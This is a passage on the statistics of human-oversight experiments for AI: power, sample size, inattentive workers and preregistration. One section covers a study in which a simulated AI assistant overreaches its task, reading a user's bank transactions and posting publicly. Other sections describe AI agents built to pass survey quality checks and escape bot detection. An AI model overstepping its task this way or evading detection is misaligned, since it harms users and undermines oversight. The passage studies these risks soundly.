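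Steen and Markert also suggest a design that needs no mixed model. They split 100 articles into 20 blocks of five and gave each block to three people who rated nothing else. An oversight study could split 240 questions into 20 blocks of 12, with the same mix of topics and model errors in each, and assign three people per arm to each block. Each block then yields one difference between the arms, and no two blocks share a person or a question, so an ordinary t-test on the 20 differences accounts for variation between both people and questions. Topics that recur in every block still need separate attention.

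Simulation can reveal fitting problems before anyone collects data. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends generating thousands of artificial datasets with an assumed effect and realistic variation, then running the planned test on each. Power is the share of these tests that give a significant result in the expected direction. The simulation also shows how often the model fails to converge, and researchers can repeat it with several values of *t*. The paper concludes that the most typical design for human ratings in language research has too little power to detect small differences between systems.

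### Showing the effect question by question

Plotting the difference between the arms for each question, with its confidence interval, shows whether an average gain is widespread or comes from a handful of questions. Sorting the questions by the size of the difference and marking those the model got wrong would make patterns easier to see. Recchia and colleagues plotted results separately for GPT-4's right and wrong answers, but not for individual questions.

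Such plots exaggerate how much the effect varies. With 53 people per arm and accuracy around 74%, the difference on a single question has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the points would be widely scattered even if the protocol helped equally everywhere. To estimate *t*, researchers should subtract this noise:

*t*² = observed variance of the differences − average squared standard error.

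If the 48 differences have a standard deviation of 17 points, *t* is √(17² − 8.5²), or about 15 points. A mixed model with a slope for questions makes a similar correction. It also pulls each question's estimate towards the average, more strongly when that estimate is noisier.

With only two people per arm on each question, as in the chatbot experiment, the standard error for one question is about 44 points, so a plot of results for individual questions would be useless. Researchers can instead group the questions by features they recorded in advance, such as the topic or whether the model was wrong. They can also repeat the main analysis with one topic left out at a time. If a 5-point gain across four equally large fields falls to zero without Lojban, the protocol raised accuracy by 20 points in Lojban and produced no average gain across the other three fields, including law and surgery.

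## How many judges are enough

A study with many questions still needs enough judges to answer them. Researchers usually choose this number with a power calculation. They assume an effect size, choose a statistical test and the power they want, and calculate how many judges they need. The result applies only to that effect size and test.

### Three published calculations

Recchia and colleagues published a power calculation for each of their two experiments, and Carro and colleagues published one for their debate study:

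| | Questioning GPT-3.5 | Researching answers online | Reading a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the calculation | 192 | 106 | 200 |
| Target effect | *d* = 0.2 | 4 more right answers out of 48 | *f* = 0.25 |
| In percentage points | about 4 | about 8 | about 60, if one protocol differs from the rest |
| Power | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Test in the calculation | Judges against the model's 75% | Guided group against control group | Interaction between protocol and prior belief |
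| Main test reported | Same | Same | Change in accuracy within each arm |

Cohen's *d*, the target in the first column, is a difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of those scores. In the chatbot experiment, people's scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so *d* = 0.2 is about 4 points. Recchia and colleagues were therefore looking for judges to score about 79%, compared with the model's 75%.

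The planned test was run as a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. With 192 people, its power is about 79%. The published figure of 85% is closer to the 87% power of a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The two-sided test was useful because judges did significantly worse than the model, which a one-sided test could not have shown.

This calculation does not cover the experiment's other main comparison, between judges who read opposing arguments and judges who did not. With 96 people in each group, the experiment has only about 28% power to detect a 4-point difference in final scores. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 800 people in total.

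For the online research experiment, the power calculation matches the main test. Power of 90% with 53 people per group implies that Recchia and colleagues expected scores to have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The actual standard deviation was only about 5 points among people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The test could therefore have detected a difference of about 3 points on those 48 questions, although it was less sensitive to effects that would hold for new questions.

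Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether the gap in accuracy between people with the right and the wrong general belief depends on the protocol, which is an interaction effect. The measure *f* is the spread of such effects across groups divided by the spread of individual answers. When people are right about half the time, individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so *f* = 0.25 corresponds to a spread of 12.5 points. If four of the five protocols had the same gap, the gap in the fifth would have to differ by about 60 points for *f* to reach 0.25. Carro and colleagues follow a common convention in calling this a medium effect, but few protocols could plausibly produce it.

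The calculation doesn't apply to the tests behind the paper's main results. One of these is McNemar's test, which compares how many people in an arm changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. In the debate arm, where a quarter of the 92 people changed their answer, the test has about 45% power to detect a true gain of 10 points, and only about 15% after correction for multiple tests. A comparison of final accuracy between the debate and consultancy arms would need a difference of about 21 points to reach 80% power. The study's total of 507 participants is large for this field, but that comparison involves only 172 of them.

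### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

A sample should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision. Conventional effect-size labels such as "small" and "medium" are a poor basis for choosing a sample size, because they don't reflect how the result will be used.

One way to choose the smallest accuracy gain a study should be able to detect is to consider costs. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 for each question that a participant researched, while accepting the model's answer costs nothing extra. If research raised accuracy 5 percentage points above accepting the model's answers, each additional right answer would cost $17.50 / 0.05, or $350. If it raised accuracy by 1 point, each would cost $1,750. A developer willing to pay at most $350 per additional right answer should plan a study that can detect a 5-point gain and doesn't need to detect a smaller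 one.

When the main worry is that judges will accept a model's errors, the sample size should be based on the share of those errors they correct. That usually takes a larger study, because only judgments on the model's wrong answers count toward that share.

### Simulating the study in advance

For simple designs, a formula gives the sample size. To detect a rise from 75% to 80% with 80% power, a study with independent judgments needs

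7.85 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

judgments in each arm. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If each person answers 12 questions, that is about 91 people per arm.

But judgments by the same person or on the same question are not independent, and simulation is the easiest way to allow for that. The steps below extend the general procedure of Card and colleagues to an oversight study, using the same 5-point gain:

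1. Choose the smallest effect of interest. Here, accuracy is 75% in the comparison arm and 80% with the protocol.
2. Fix the design. Each person answers 12 questions from a pool of 240, and both arms answer every question equally often.
3. Set the variation. People's skill varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. Questions differ in difficulty, and the protocol's effect also varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of 15 points around the average gain of 5.
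4. Generate the data. For each person and question, combine the baseline, the person's skill and the question's difficulty, and add that question's protocol effect if the person is in the protocol arm. The result is a probability of being right, from which the program draws a right or wrong answer. Working in log-odds keeps every probability between 0 and 100%, but the averages then need adjusting until they come out at 75% and 80%.
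5. Run the planned test on these data, including any exclusion rules and any simpler model that the team would fall back on.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times. Power is the share of runs with a significant result in the expected direction.
7. Do the same with an average gain of zero. If far more than 5% of the runs are significant, the test is unsuitable.

The hardest part is choosing a value for the variation in step 3. Pilot data or published data from a similar study are the best guide, and Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of plausible values instead of just one.

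For this example, a formula approximates what the simulation would show. If *n* people in each arm answer *m* questions each from a pool of *I*, the squared standard error of the difference is roughly

2*s*²/*n* + (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*nm*) + *t*²/*I*,

where *s* is the variation in skill, *t* is the variation in the protocol's effect, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The resulting power is:

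| People per arm | Same effect on every question | *t* = 15 points | *t* = 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | 44% | 34% |
| 100 | 77% | 67% | 46% |
| 150 | 91% | 80% | 53% |
| 200 | 97% | 87% | 57% |
| 300 | over 99% | 94% | 62% |

If *t* is 15 points, the study needs about 150 people per arm. The simple formula's 91 people per arm would give it about 64% power. If *t* is 30 points, recruiting more people helps very little, so the team needs more questions.

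Comparing judges with deference to the model takes fewer judgments, because the model's score on the chosen questions is already known and the study needs no second group of people. Distinguishing judges who are 80% accurate from a fixed 75% baseline takes about 560 independent judgments, compared with about 2,200 across two arms. This comparison would show whether judges beat the model on those questions, but not whether the protocol was the reason.

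For a long time, studies of language technology paid little attention to power calculations. Card and colleagues examined 41 papers, all from a 2019 conference, in which people rated the output of language systems. The typical experiment had three workers rating 100 items. Using variation estimated from larger datasets, they found that this design usually had too little power to detect a difference between two systems smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. About a third of the experiments did not report how many ratings each item received, so readers could not have calculated their power. The 2022 chatbot study was not much larger, with four workers per task in its final analysis and 100 questions in each condition.

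### What a null result allows

With 50 people per arm and *t* at 15 points, the simulated study would miss a real 5-point gain more than half the time. Its confidence interval would extend about 5.4 points on either side of the estimate, so an observed gain of 2 points would have an interval of about −3 to +7, which would rule out a gain of 10 points but not one of 5.

Some researchers instead calculate a study's power afterwards from the effect they observed. Card and colleagues advise against this. The calculation adds no information beyond the p-value, since a p-value of exactly .05 always gives a calculated power of about 50%.

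To show that two protocols perform about equally well, researchers usually decide in advance on the largest difference they will ignore, called the equivalence margin. They then run two one-sided tests against that margin, one in each direction. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

On the 48 questions in the study, the 90% interval for the effect of the research guidelines that GPT-4 wrote runs from about −3 to 0 points. With a margin of 4 points, guided and unguided research were equivalent on those questions. For new questions of the same kind, the interval is about −5 to +3 if *t* is 15 points, so the data do not establish equivalence with that margin. Recchia and colleagues did not set a margin, so this is only an illustration.

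A non-inferiority test checks only that a protocol's overall accuracy is not worse than the baseline's by more than a chosen margin. It suits a protocol with some other advantage, such as being cheaper or catching more errors. The protocol passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies above minus the margin, so the result depends heavily on the margin chosen. For example, the judges who questioned GPT-3.5 scored between 1 and 7 points below the model (95% interval). With a margin of 8 points, they would pass as non-inferior to deferring to the model, even though they were significantly worse.

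Narrower margins require many more judgments. If two arms are both 75% accurate, showing that they are within 5 points of each other takes nearly 1,300 independent judgments per arm, and showing that they are within 2 points takes about 8,000.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

A study with low power also tends to overestimate the effects it does detect. Card and colleagues illustrate this with a survey in which 65% of people truly prefer system B to system A. With a sample of 25 people, the survey has about 30% power, and an exact test is significant in B's favour only if at least 18 of them (72%) prefer B. Every significant result in B's favour therefore overstates the true preference. With a sample of 100, power is over 80% and the average overstatement is small.

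The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described two such errors in 2014. A type M error gets the magnitude of an effect wrong, and a type S error gets its sign wrong. In the simulated oversight study, 20 people per arm would give about 22% power to detect the true 5-point gain. Only gains above about 8 points would be significant, and they would average nearly 11 points, more than twice the true gain. With 150 people per arm, the average significant gain would be 5.6 points. Sign errors are rare in this example, but if the true gain were 1 point, about a quarter of the significant results with 20 people per arm would have the wrong sign.

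This may have happened in the debate experiment. If 18 people in the debate arm had moved to the right answer and 5 to the wrong one, instead of 19 and 4, the result would not have survived the correction for multiple tests. The published gain of 16 points is therefore the smallest that could have been significant, given how many people changed their answers. If the true gain is nearer the 10 points found by pooling everyone who read a debate, any significant gain in this arm would have been well above it.

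Exaggerated estimates also lead to underpowered follow-up studies. A team that assumed the true gain was 16 points would calculate that about 70 people give 80% power to replicate it within one arm. If the true gain is 10 points, the replication would have about 40% power and would probably fail to detect it.

### Workers who pay no attention

Judges recruited online differ in how seriously they take the task, and those who click through without reading make effects harder to detect. Suppose a share *f* of workers answer without regard to the protocol and are equally accurate in both arms. Only the others can benefit, so an effect of *D* points shrinks to (1 − *f*)*D*. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so it increases by a factor of

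1/(1 − *f*)².

If 10% of workers are inattentive, a study needs 23% more people to keep the same power. With 20% it needs 56% more, and with 50% it needs four times as many. In the simulated study, 20% inattentive workers would shrink the 5-point gain to 4 points and, with 150 people per arm, reduce power from 80% to about 65%.

Excluding careless workers requires fewer recruits than offsetting their answers with a larger sample, provided the researchers can identify them. If 20% fail a perfect attention check, the team has to recruit only 25% more people to replace them. Real checks also reject some careful people and miss some careless ones. Checks are safest before the protocol begins, because the protocol cannot affect who passes. In their chatbot experiment, Recchia and colleagues excluded people who got more than three comprehension questions wrong during the instructions and people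 who averaged under two minutes per question. A minimum time is riskier, because judges with two arguments to read will naturally take longer.

The quality of human answers seems to depend heavily on the recruitment platform. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preregistered study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, found large differences in quality and rated companies with their own participant panels (direct panels) above marketplaces that resell access to other panels. In an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research*, Bradley (2026) put the cost of each respondent who met a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Bradley runs Prolific, a direct panel whose researchers led the ten-platform study, so independent figures would be more convincing.

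### What screening costs

A stricter approach is to train judges and keep only the best. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and kept 21 after training and a test phase. They based the selection on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They did not use the correct answers, because they wanted to imitate a situation in which nobody has them.

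This screening probably removed many careless judges, but it also narrowed the population the results apply to. The 88% accuracy with debate is for people who came by referral, completed training and passed the test. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 10 points for the 70% of people who pass such a test and does nothing for the rest. A study that screened its judges would measure a gain of 10 points, while one that didn't would measure 7. Selecting judges for good explanations could have this effect, since people who explain their decisions well may also benefit more from reading arguments.

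Selecting judges for agreement also risks choosing people who share the same mistakes, as the practitioners who predicted A/B test results did. The scores of similar judges also vary less, which makes a test across judges look more precise without showing how other judges would do.

None of this is a problem if the people who eventually oversee AI systems are selected the same way. An AI company can train and test its reviewers, so a study of screened judges may be closer to real use than a study of ordinary crowdworkers. Screening for high ability fits less well with the purpose of sandwiching, which is why the 2022 chatbot study left out its two best workers.

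### Workers who ask an AI

Crowdworkers can now use a language model to do the task for them. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from an AI agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and from an agent that maintains its own account on a recruitment platform with no human involvement. The evidence is much stronger for people using AI than for agents acting alone.

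In 2023, about a third of 161 Prolific workers appeared to use a language model when asked to summarise scientific abstracts, according to *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). In a second experiment with 720 workers, directly asking them not to use such tools and also showing the text as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 whom strict checks had identified as using a model admitted it.

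Summarising is especially tempting to hand over to AI, so these rates may not apply to judging answers. More recent estimates vary widely. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports clear signs of AI use in up to 45% of submissions in one laboratory's studies, including an answer with the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

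In the keystroke study's simulations, the 9% of participants suspected of cheating shrank observed effects by about 10% and increased the sample size needed for the same power by up to 30%. The dilution formula gives a 21% increase for the same share of cheaters. The rest may arise because the suspected cheaters outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which made the results more variable.

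Studies disagree about how much autonomous agents threaten online surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed nearly all the usual quality checks and warned that such agents could undermine them. The ten-platform study led by Prolific's researchers then looked for agents in practice, flagging 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor and looked like those of scripted bots, whereas real AI agents outperformed people on nearly every measure when the researchers gave them the same survey.

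*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But failing such a test doesn't prove that an agent took the survey, because a careless person might fail too. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* concedes that the response patterns that had earlier raised suspicion of bots on Prolific were not enough to establish their presence, but it maintains that the threat is real.

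The low estimate depends on Prolific's own detector. In a test reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Those AI surveys came from only five systems, however, so the test provides little evidence of how well the detector would catch an agent built to avoid detection. Westwood declined to join the study, saying that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders cannot examine the detector. Rothschild and colleagues similarly complain that Westwood has not released the code for the agent. One member of Rothschild's group works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

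In response, the recruitment platform Prolific launched bot checks in February 2026 and promises to refund twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected. CloudResearch, another recruitment company, says it can detect current agents with 100% accuracy from their mouse movements and timing, and has backed a $50,000 competition to build one that escapes detection.

These measures don't solve the main problem for oversight studies. Prolific's separate check for AI-written answers works on free text, while judges usually choose between fixed options. Someone who reads a question on a laptop, asks a chatbot on a phone and clicks the recommended answer moves the mouse like anyone else. Screen recordings, which Recchia and colleagues required in their research experiment, would not show the phone either.

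### Why the unaided arm suffers most

An unaided arm measures what people can do without AI, so participants who secretly use it turn the baseline into a partly assisted one. If people alone are right with probability *u*, and a share *g* of them copy a model that is right with probability *m*, the arm's accuracy becomes

(1 − *g*)*u* + *gm*.

Suppose someone repeated the chatbot experiment, in which accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, with a separate unaided arm. If 20% of the people in that arm copied answers from a newer model that was 90% accurate, the arm would score 62%, and the protocol's apparent benefit would fall from 16 points to 9. Detecting the smaller difference would take about three times as many people. If the same share of workers were inattentive instead, the benefit would fall only to about 13 points.

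Copying in the protocol arm causes a different error. Judges who consult a better model than the one they are overseeing may beat deference even if the protocol didn't help. But judges in this arm already have an AI adviser, so they have less reason to look for help. Copying is therefore likely to be more common in the unaided arm, which can make a protocol look worse than it is.

Researchers can sometimes use the data to check roughly whether participants used outside help. Carro and colleagues told participants not to use chatbots or any other outside source. Across all five arms, 49.3% of first answers were right. If one participant in ten had copied a model that was right 90% of the time, and everyone else had guessed, about 54% of first answers would have been right, just outside the 95% interval. Widespread copying therefore seems unlikely. Some copying could still have gone unnoticed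 if participants without help did worse than chance, which is plausible because many of them held the wrong general belief.

Another check is to compare the unaided arm's accuracy on questions that a popular model gets right with its accuracy on those the model gets wrong. Copying the model's answers raises accuracy on the questions it gets right and lowers it on the others, so if both sets are equally hard for people, the gap in accuracy equals the share who copied. But many questions that are hard for models are also hard for people. In the complementarity study by Shi and colleagues, unaided raters were right on 78% of the items that Gemini got right and 36% of those it got wrong. Shared difficulty may explain the whole gap, but copying would produce the same pattern.

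Testing a supervised group in a room without phones would separate the two explanations. If that group scored 55% and the online group scored 62% on the same questions, copying would be a likely reason, provided the groups were otherwise similar. Detecting that 7-point difference with 80% power would take about 770 independent judgments per group, so a handful of supervised people would not be enough.

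## What three preregistered plans fixed and what changed

Recchia and colleagues registered a plan for each of their two experiments before collecting data, and departed from both. Yan (2026) registered a plan for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of how people control AI agents, but the plan had no adequate test for what became the main finding. None of the changes overturns a study's main result, though some limit what the secondary findings can support.

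### A faulty model and a wider pool of judges

Recchia and colleagues registered eight hypotheses for the chatbot experiment, each with a predicted direction. One was that judges would beat the model. They also fixed the sample at 192 people and replaced everyone they excluded until they reached that number.

The plan contained a logical error. Most of its statistical models grouped participants under protocol as a random effect, which treats the experiment's two protocols (conversation with and without opposing arguments) as a random sample from a larger population. The same models also had to estimate the difference between those two protocols. Any difference could then be attributed either to the arguments or to random variation between protocols, and two protocols are too few to tell these apart. The researchers removed the grouping and kept separate random effects for people and questions.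 They report that this did not meaningfully change any result. The deviation does not weaken the conclusions, since the registered version could not have tested the effect of the arguments properly.

The statistical models that failed to fit are a somewhat bigger problem, because the researchers chose simpler ones only after seeing the planned ones fail. A team could then try dropping different terms and keep the version it likes best. Recchia and colleagues limited this risk by dropping all the extra terms at once. The accuracy test of the opposing arguments used only the simpler model. But a related test, on the probability that judges gave to the right answer, had similar p-values with the planned model (.35) and the simpler one (.38), so the choice of model probably didn't hide a benefit. The comparison with the AI model's 75% used a t-test, so it didn't have this problem.

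The recruitment rules changed, as the plan allowed. The researchers wanted UK Prolific users who had taken an earlier reasoning test and had no professional experience in medicine or law and no experience with Lojban. If too few signed up, the researchers would accept any UK user with a 97% approval rate and a suitable computer. Too many people from the earlier test dropped out, so after a 20-person pilot the researchers switched to the wider pool. That pool may have included some doctors and lawyers, who would have been better able to catch the model's errors. This would have been a serious problem if the judges had outscored the model, but they scored lower, so the change makes the negative result slightly more convincing.

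Recchia and colleagues presented a shorter version at the AAAI conference in 2026, in which they called the experiment preliminary and left out the main registered comparison, between all the judges and the model. They reported only the separate comparisons for judges who had read opposing arguments and those who had not, which the plan listed as secondary. A reader who sees only these could easily conclude that the arguments helped, although the planned test did not find that they did.

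### New pay halfway through

The plan for the online research experiment was narrower: its three hypotheses were all about whether GPT-4's research guidelines helped. It set out two waves of recruitment, of 70 and 36 people. Three people dropped out of the first wave, so the researchers recruited three more in the second to reach the planned total of 106.

The pay and the instructions changed between the waves. First-wave participants earned $840 for the 48 questions and could earn another $100 by explaining their answers. Second-wave participants earned $860 plus $15 for each right answer, which came to about $500 at 74% accuracy. First-wave participants who finished a question early had to spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking claims in GPT-4's answer, while second-wave participants could stop.

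Within each wave, the researchers randomly assigned people to the guided and control groups, which had the same pay and instructions. The changes therefore cannot create a difference between the groups, but they do make the overall result an average over two versions of the task, with 63% of the people in one and 37% in the other.

In an exploratory analysis of each wave, the guidelines appeared to do harm in the first wave. The guided group scored 72% and the control group 74% (p = .027), and the guided group also did worse on both confidence-based outcomes. In the second wave, the guided group scored 75% and the control group 74% (p = .54). Recchia and colleagues suggest that the bonuses and the freedom to take longer may have encouraged more thorough research and masked the harm, but they add that the second wave was small.

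That explanation assumes that the effect really differed between the waves. A significant result in one wave and a nonsignificant result in the other do not show this, for the reason Bland and Altman gave about separate tests within groups. Comparing the waves directly, using the published figures and assuming groups of equal size, gives a p-value of about .07 for accuracy and .15 for each confidence outcome. The analysis by wave also involved six tests. Multiplying the smallest p-value, .018, by six to correct for this gives .11, although this correction is somewhat too strict because the three outcomes overlap. Harm under flat pay is a reasonable hypothesis for another study, but the registered test on all 106 people (p = .19) remains the better guide to whether the guidelines affected accuracy.

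The researchers also do not state whether anyone had compared the groups before they changed the pay. If they had already seen the guided group falling behind, the second wave would partly be an attempt to repair the result. They attribute the changes to what they saw as flaws in the instructions and incentives.

The unplanned group of ten people who worked without AI does not affect the randomised comparison, but the group's results can only suggest questions for later research.

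### Permission rules for AI agents

Yan studied oversight of actions instead of answers. Participants who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly about the trip.

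Participants in one arm approved or refused each of the assistant's actions. In the automated arm, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including every one that overreached, to the participant. In the rules arm, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

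People who set rules blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for people who decided on each action individually and 54% in the automated arm. The people who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 67% of the overreach the assistant asked them about.

The plan fixed the outcomes, the types of statistical model and the exclusion criteria. These criteria, which concerned completion time and survey responses, reduced 121 submissions to 113. The plan also specified a Holm correction for two directional predictions: that rules would take less of people's time than approving every action, and that they would match people's stated preferences better than automated review would. Neither prediction held (p = .283 and p = .805 before correction).

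The overreach finding comes from a separate registered hypothesis, for which the plan set no margin or correction. Yan therefore ran a stricter check afterwards that corrected for six tests. The rules arm still blocked significantly less overreach than the arm that approved every action (p = .009), but not significantly less than the automated arm (p = .068). The finding also went against the expectation that rules would strengthen control, so it is unlikely to have come from a search for a welcome result. It is fairly secure for the comparison with approving every action but tentative for the comparison with automated review.

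A change in recruitment is harder to assess. Yan first assigned people to the three arms at random, then recruited more people for the rules arm alone to even out the numbers. As a result, 19 of the 35 people in that arm were not randomly assigned. Without them, the gap in blocked overreach between the rules arm and the arm that approved every action is 25 points instead of 20, so they did not create the result.

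Before the extra recruitment, the rules arm had only 16 of the 94 people analysed, which is a problem in itself. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each arm, chance would leave so few in the rules arm in less than one in a thousand studies. One possible reason is that more people gave up in the rules arm, which had an extra step at the start. If so, those who finished may differ from the people in the other arms, and recruiting more finishers would not remove the difference.

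### The margin nobody registered

Participants completed nearly all the required actions in every arm. Yan doesn't claim from this that rules do no harm to useful work, because the plan contained no non-inferiority margin.

To register a margin, Yan would have had to decide how many missed actions are tolerable. With 11 required actions a day, a margin of 3 percentage points allows about one extra missed action every three days. In the original random sample, people with rules completed 0.7 points more required actions than people with automated review, with an interval from −1.9 to +3.4. Rules would pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 1, so anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can choose one that passes.

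The margin also determines the sample size. Judging by the published interval, the study had 80% power to show non-inferiority in blocking overreach only if the margin was at least about 17 points. Few people would accept a margin that wide for a safety measure. A 5-point margin would have required about 800 people across the two arms instead of 69, even for a claim limited to these seven actions.

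A registered margin would also have strengthened the unfavorable finding. The rules did worse than approving every action, with an interval of 8 to 32 points for the difference. With a registered margin of 5 points, Yan could have concluded that the rules were worse by more than the margin, which is a stronger claim than that the two arms differed.

### What an oversight plan should fix

The most important entry is the primary baseline. The chatbot plan specified the model's own accuracy, so the researchers could not quietly make the 16-point gain over unaided judgment their main result. A plan can include secondary baselines as long as it identifies which baseline will be used to test the hypothesis.

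The rule for scoring undecided judges can move a result by several points. In the chatbot experiment, an answer counted as right only if the judge gave it more than 50%, so a judge who was exactly undecided scored zero. In the research experiment, an undecided judge scored half a point. Suppose 10% of the first answers in the chatbot experiment were undecided and none of the final ones were. Half a point for each would have raised the starting accuracy from 55% to 60% and cut the gain from 16 points to 11. If instead 8% of the final answers were undecided, half points would have raised the final score from 71% to 75%, eliminating the shortfall against the model. Recchia and colleagues fixed both rules in advance, so they did not pick them to suit the results. Because the rules differ, the scores of the two experiments are not strictly comparable. Studies with majority votes need a similar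 rule for ties.

Exclusion rules should cover people who leave partway as well as people who fail a check, as the small rules arm in Yan's study shows. Plans also need a rule for missing data. Nine people in the research experiment did not answer questions about their background, so the main mixed model left them out. The plan included an analysis without those background variables, which covered all 106 people and gave the same pattern.

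A stopping rule sets when recruitment ends and who may look at the results before then. A team that tests its data after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive, rather than the intended 5%.

A preregistration should describe the AI side of the study in as much detail as the human side. Vaccaro recommends registering the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt and the date of access, because a provider may change a model without renaming it. The plan should also disclose how many prompts and models the team tried in pilots, since the chosen prompt may simply have happened to produce the expected result. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt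 and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite. In an oversight study, undisclosed tuning is most likely on the AI side, because rewriting a debater's prompt takes little effort, while recruiting another hundred judges is expensive. Yan avoided changes during the study by generating the automated arm's decisions the day before recruitment began and using the same ones for everybody.

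The choice of questions determines how hard deference is to beat. For the chatbot experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in several fields and kept four in which it was right about 75% of the time. A plan should state such a selection rule and forbid changing the questions once judges have started. It should also name the simpler analysis to use if a statistical model does not converge.

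Some deviations are unavoidable, so the plan should explain how the team will record them. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a study of AI judges, Han and Kim (2026) list every change with its date, the reason and the stage the experiment had reached. For example, they relaxed a preliminary check after one judge model failed it. They applied the relaxed rule to 67 earlier runs of the check and found that it would have changed no other outcome. This entry lets readers see that the change was convenient but had little effect.

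### A specimen plan

*OSF Pre-registration*, a form for registering studies, calls for specific, testable hypotheses and, where a hypothesis is directional, a statement of the direction. A plan for one hypothesis about debate could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Judges who see the model's answer and then read a debate are right more often than the model |
| Primary baseline | Deference, which scores 75% on the chosen questions |
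| Smallest effect of interest | 5 percentage points |
| Questions | 240 two-choice questions, drawn at random from a named set until the model is right on 180 and wrong on 60; 20 blocks of 12, each with 9 right and 3 wrong model answers |
| Judges | 140 people, seven per block, each answering one block |
| Stopping rule | Recruitment ends at 140 complete sets of answers or after eight weeks; nobody compares scores with the baseline before then |
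| Model | Exact version, settings and prompts attached; all debates generated and stored before recruitment |
| Scoring | Right if the judge gives the correct answer more than 50%; exactly 50% counts as half |
| Exclusions | Anyone who fails two of three comprehension questions before the first debate |
| People who leave partway | Replaced in the main analysis; a second analysis includes them and counts each missing answer as acceptance of the model's |
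| Test | Average score in each block minus 75%; two-sided t-test on the 20 differences |
| Fallback | If fewer than 140 people finish, the same test on those who did |
| Interpretation | A benefit if the 95% interval lies above zero; too small to matter if it lies below 5 points; inconclusive if it contains both |
| Deviations | Dated log with the reason for each change and whether anyone had seen scores |

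This plan has about 80% power if judges reach 80% accuracy, their skill varies by 5 points, and their accuracy varies by 20 points among questions the model got right and among those it got wrong. The blocks follow Steen and Markert's design, which needs no mixed model. The team would need another arm and another hypothesis to show that the debate caused a positive result.

### A public registry and a private timestamp

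Recchia et al. and Yan registered their plans on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The American Psychological Association accepts such repositories for its open-practice badges and requires a record that is "time-stamped, immutable, and permanent". Researchers can still update a registered plan, but some registries keep the old text. One is the AEA RCT Registry (2026), which economists use. Its page for a study of about 3,000 Prolific participants lists the fields the researchers changed between 29 April and 28 May 2026, with columns for the old and new text.

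Han and Kim instead stored their plan in their own version-control system, software that records successive versions of files. They had fixed a list of settings before the evaluation, and they computed a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. They state that this is a self-registration, not an entry in an external registry.

The difference is who vouches for the date. Authors can usually change the timestamps and history of their own files. A hash proves that a file existed on a given day only if somebody else received the hash that day, but Han and Kim published theirs in the same paper as the results. Authors could also write several private plans and publish only the one that fits. Nothing suggests that Han and Kim did so, and their long list of awkward changes makes their account credible, but readers have to trust them on the timing. They could have confirmed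 the date for free by posting the hash publicly before the experiment.

A registry records when someone filed a plan, but it can't show whether that person had already looked at the data.

### Does preregistration reduce selective reporting?

Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than others, as one would expect if registration limits selective reporting. In a 2019 comparison of psychology papers, Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz found a median effect, expressed as a correlation, of .16 with preregistration and .36 without.

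Registered Reports provide the clearest contrast. For these, a journal reviews the plan before the data exist and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Some of this gap may exist because researchers prefer the format for testing hypotheses they doubt, including by repeating earlier studies. But a 96% success rate would be implausible even if nearly every hypothesis were true, because few studies have that much power.

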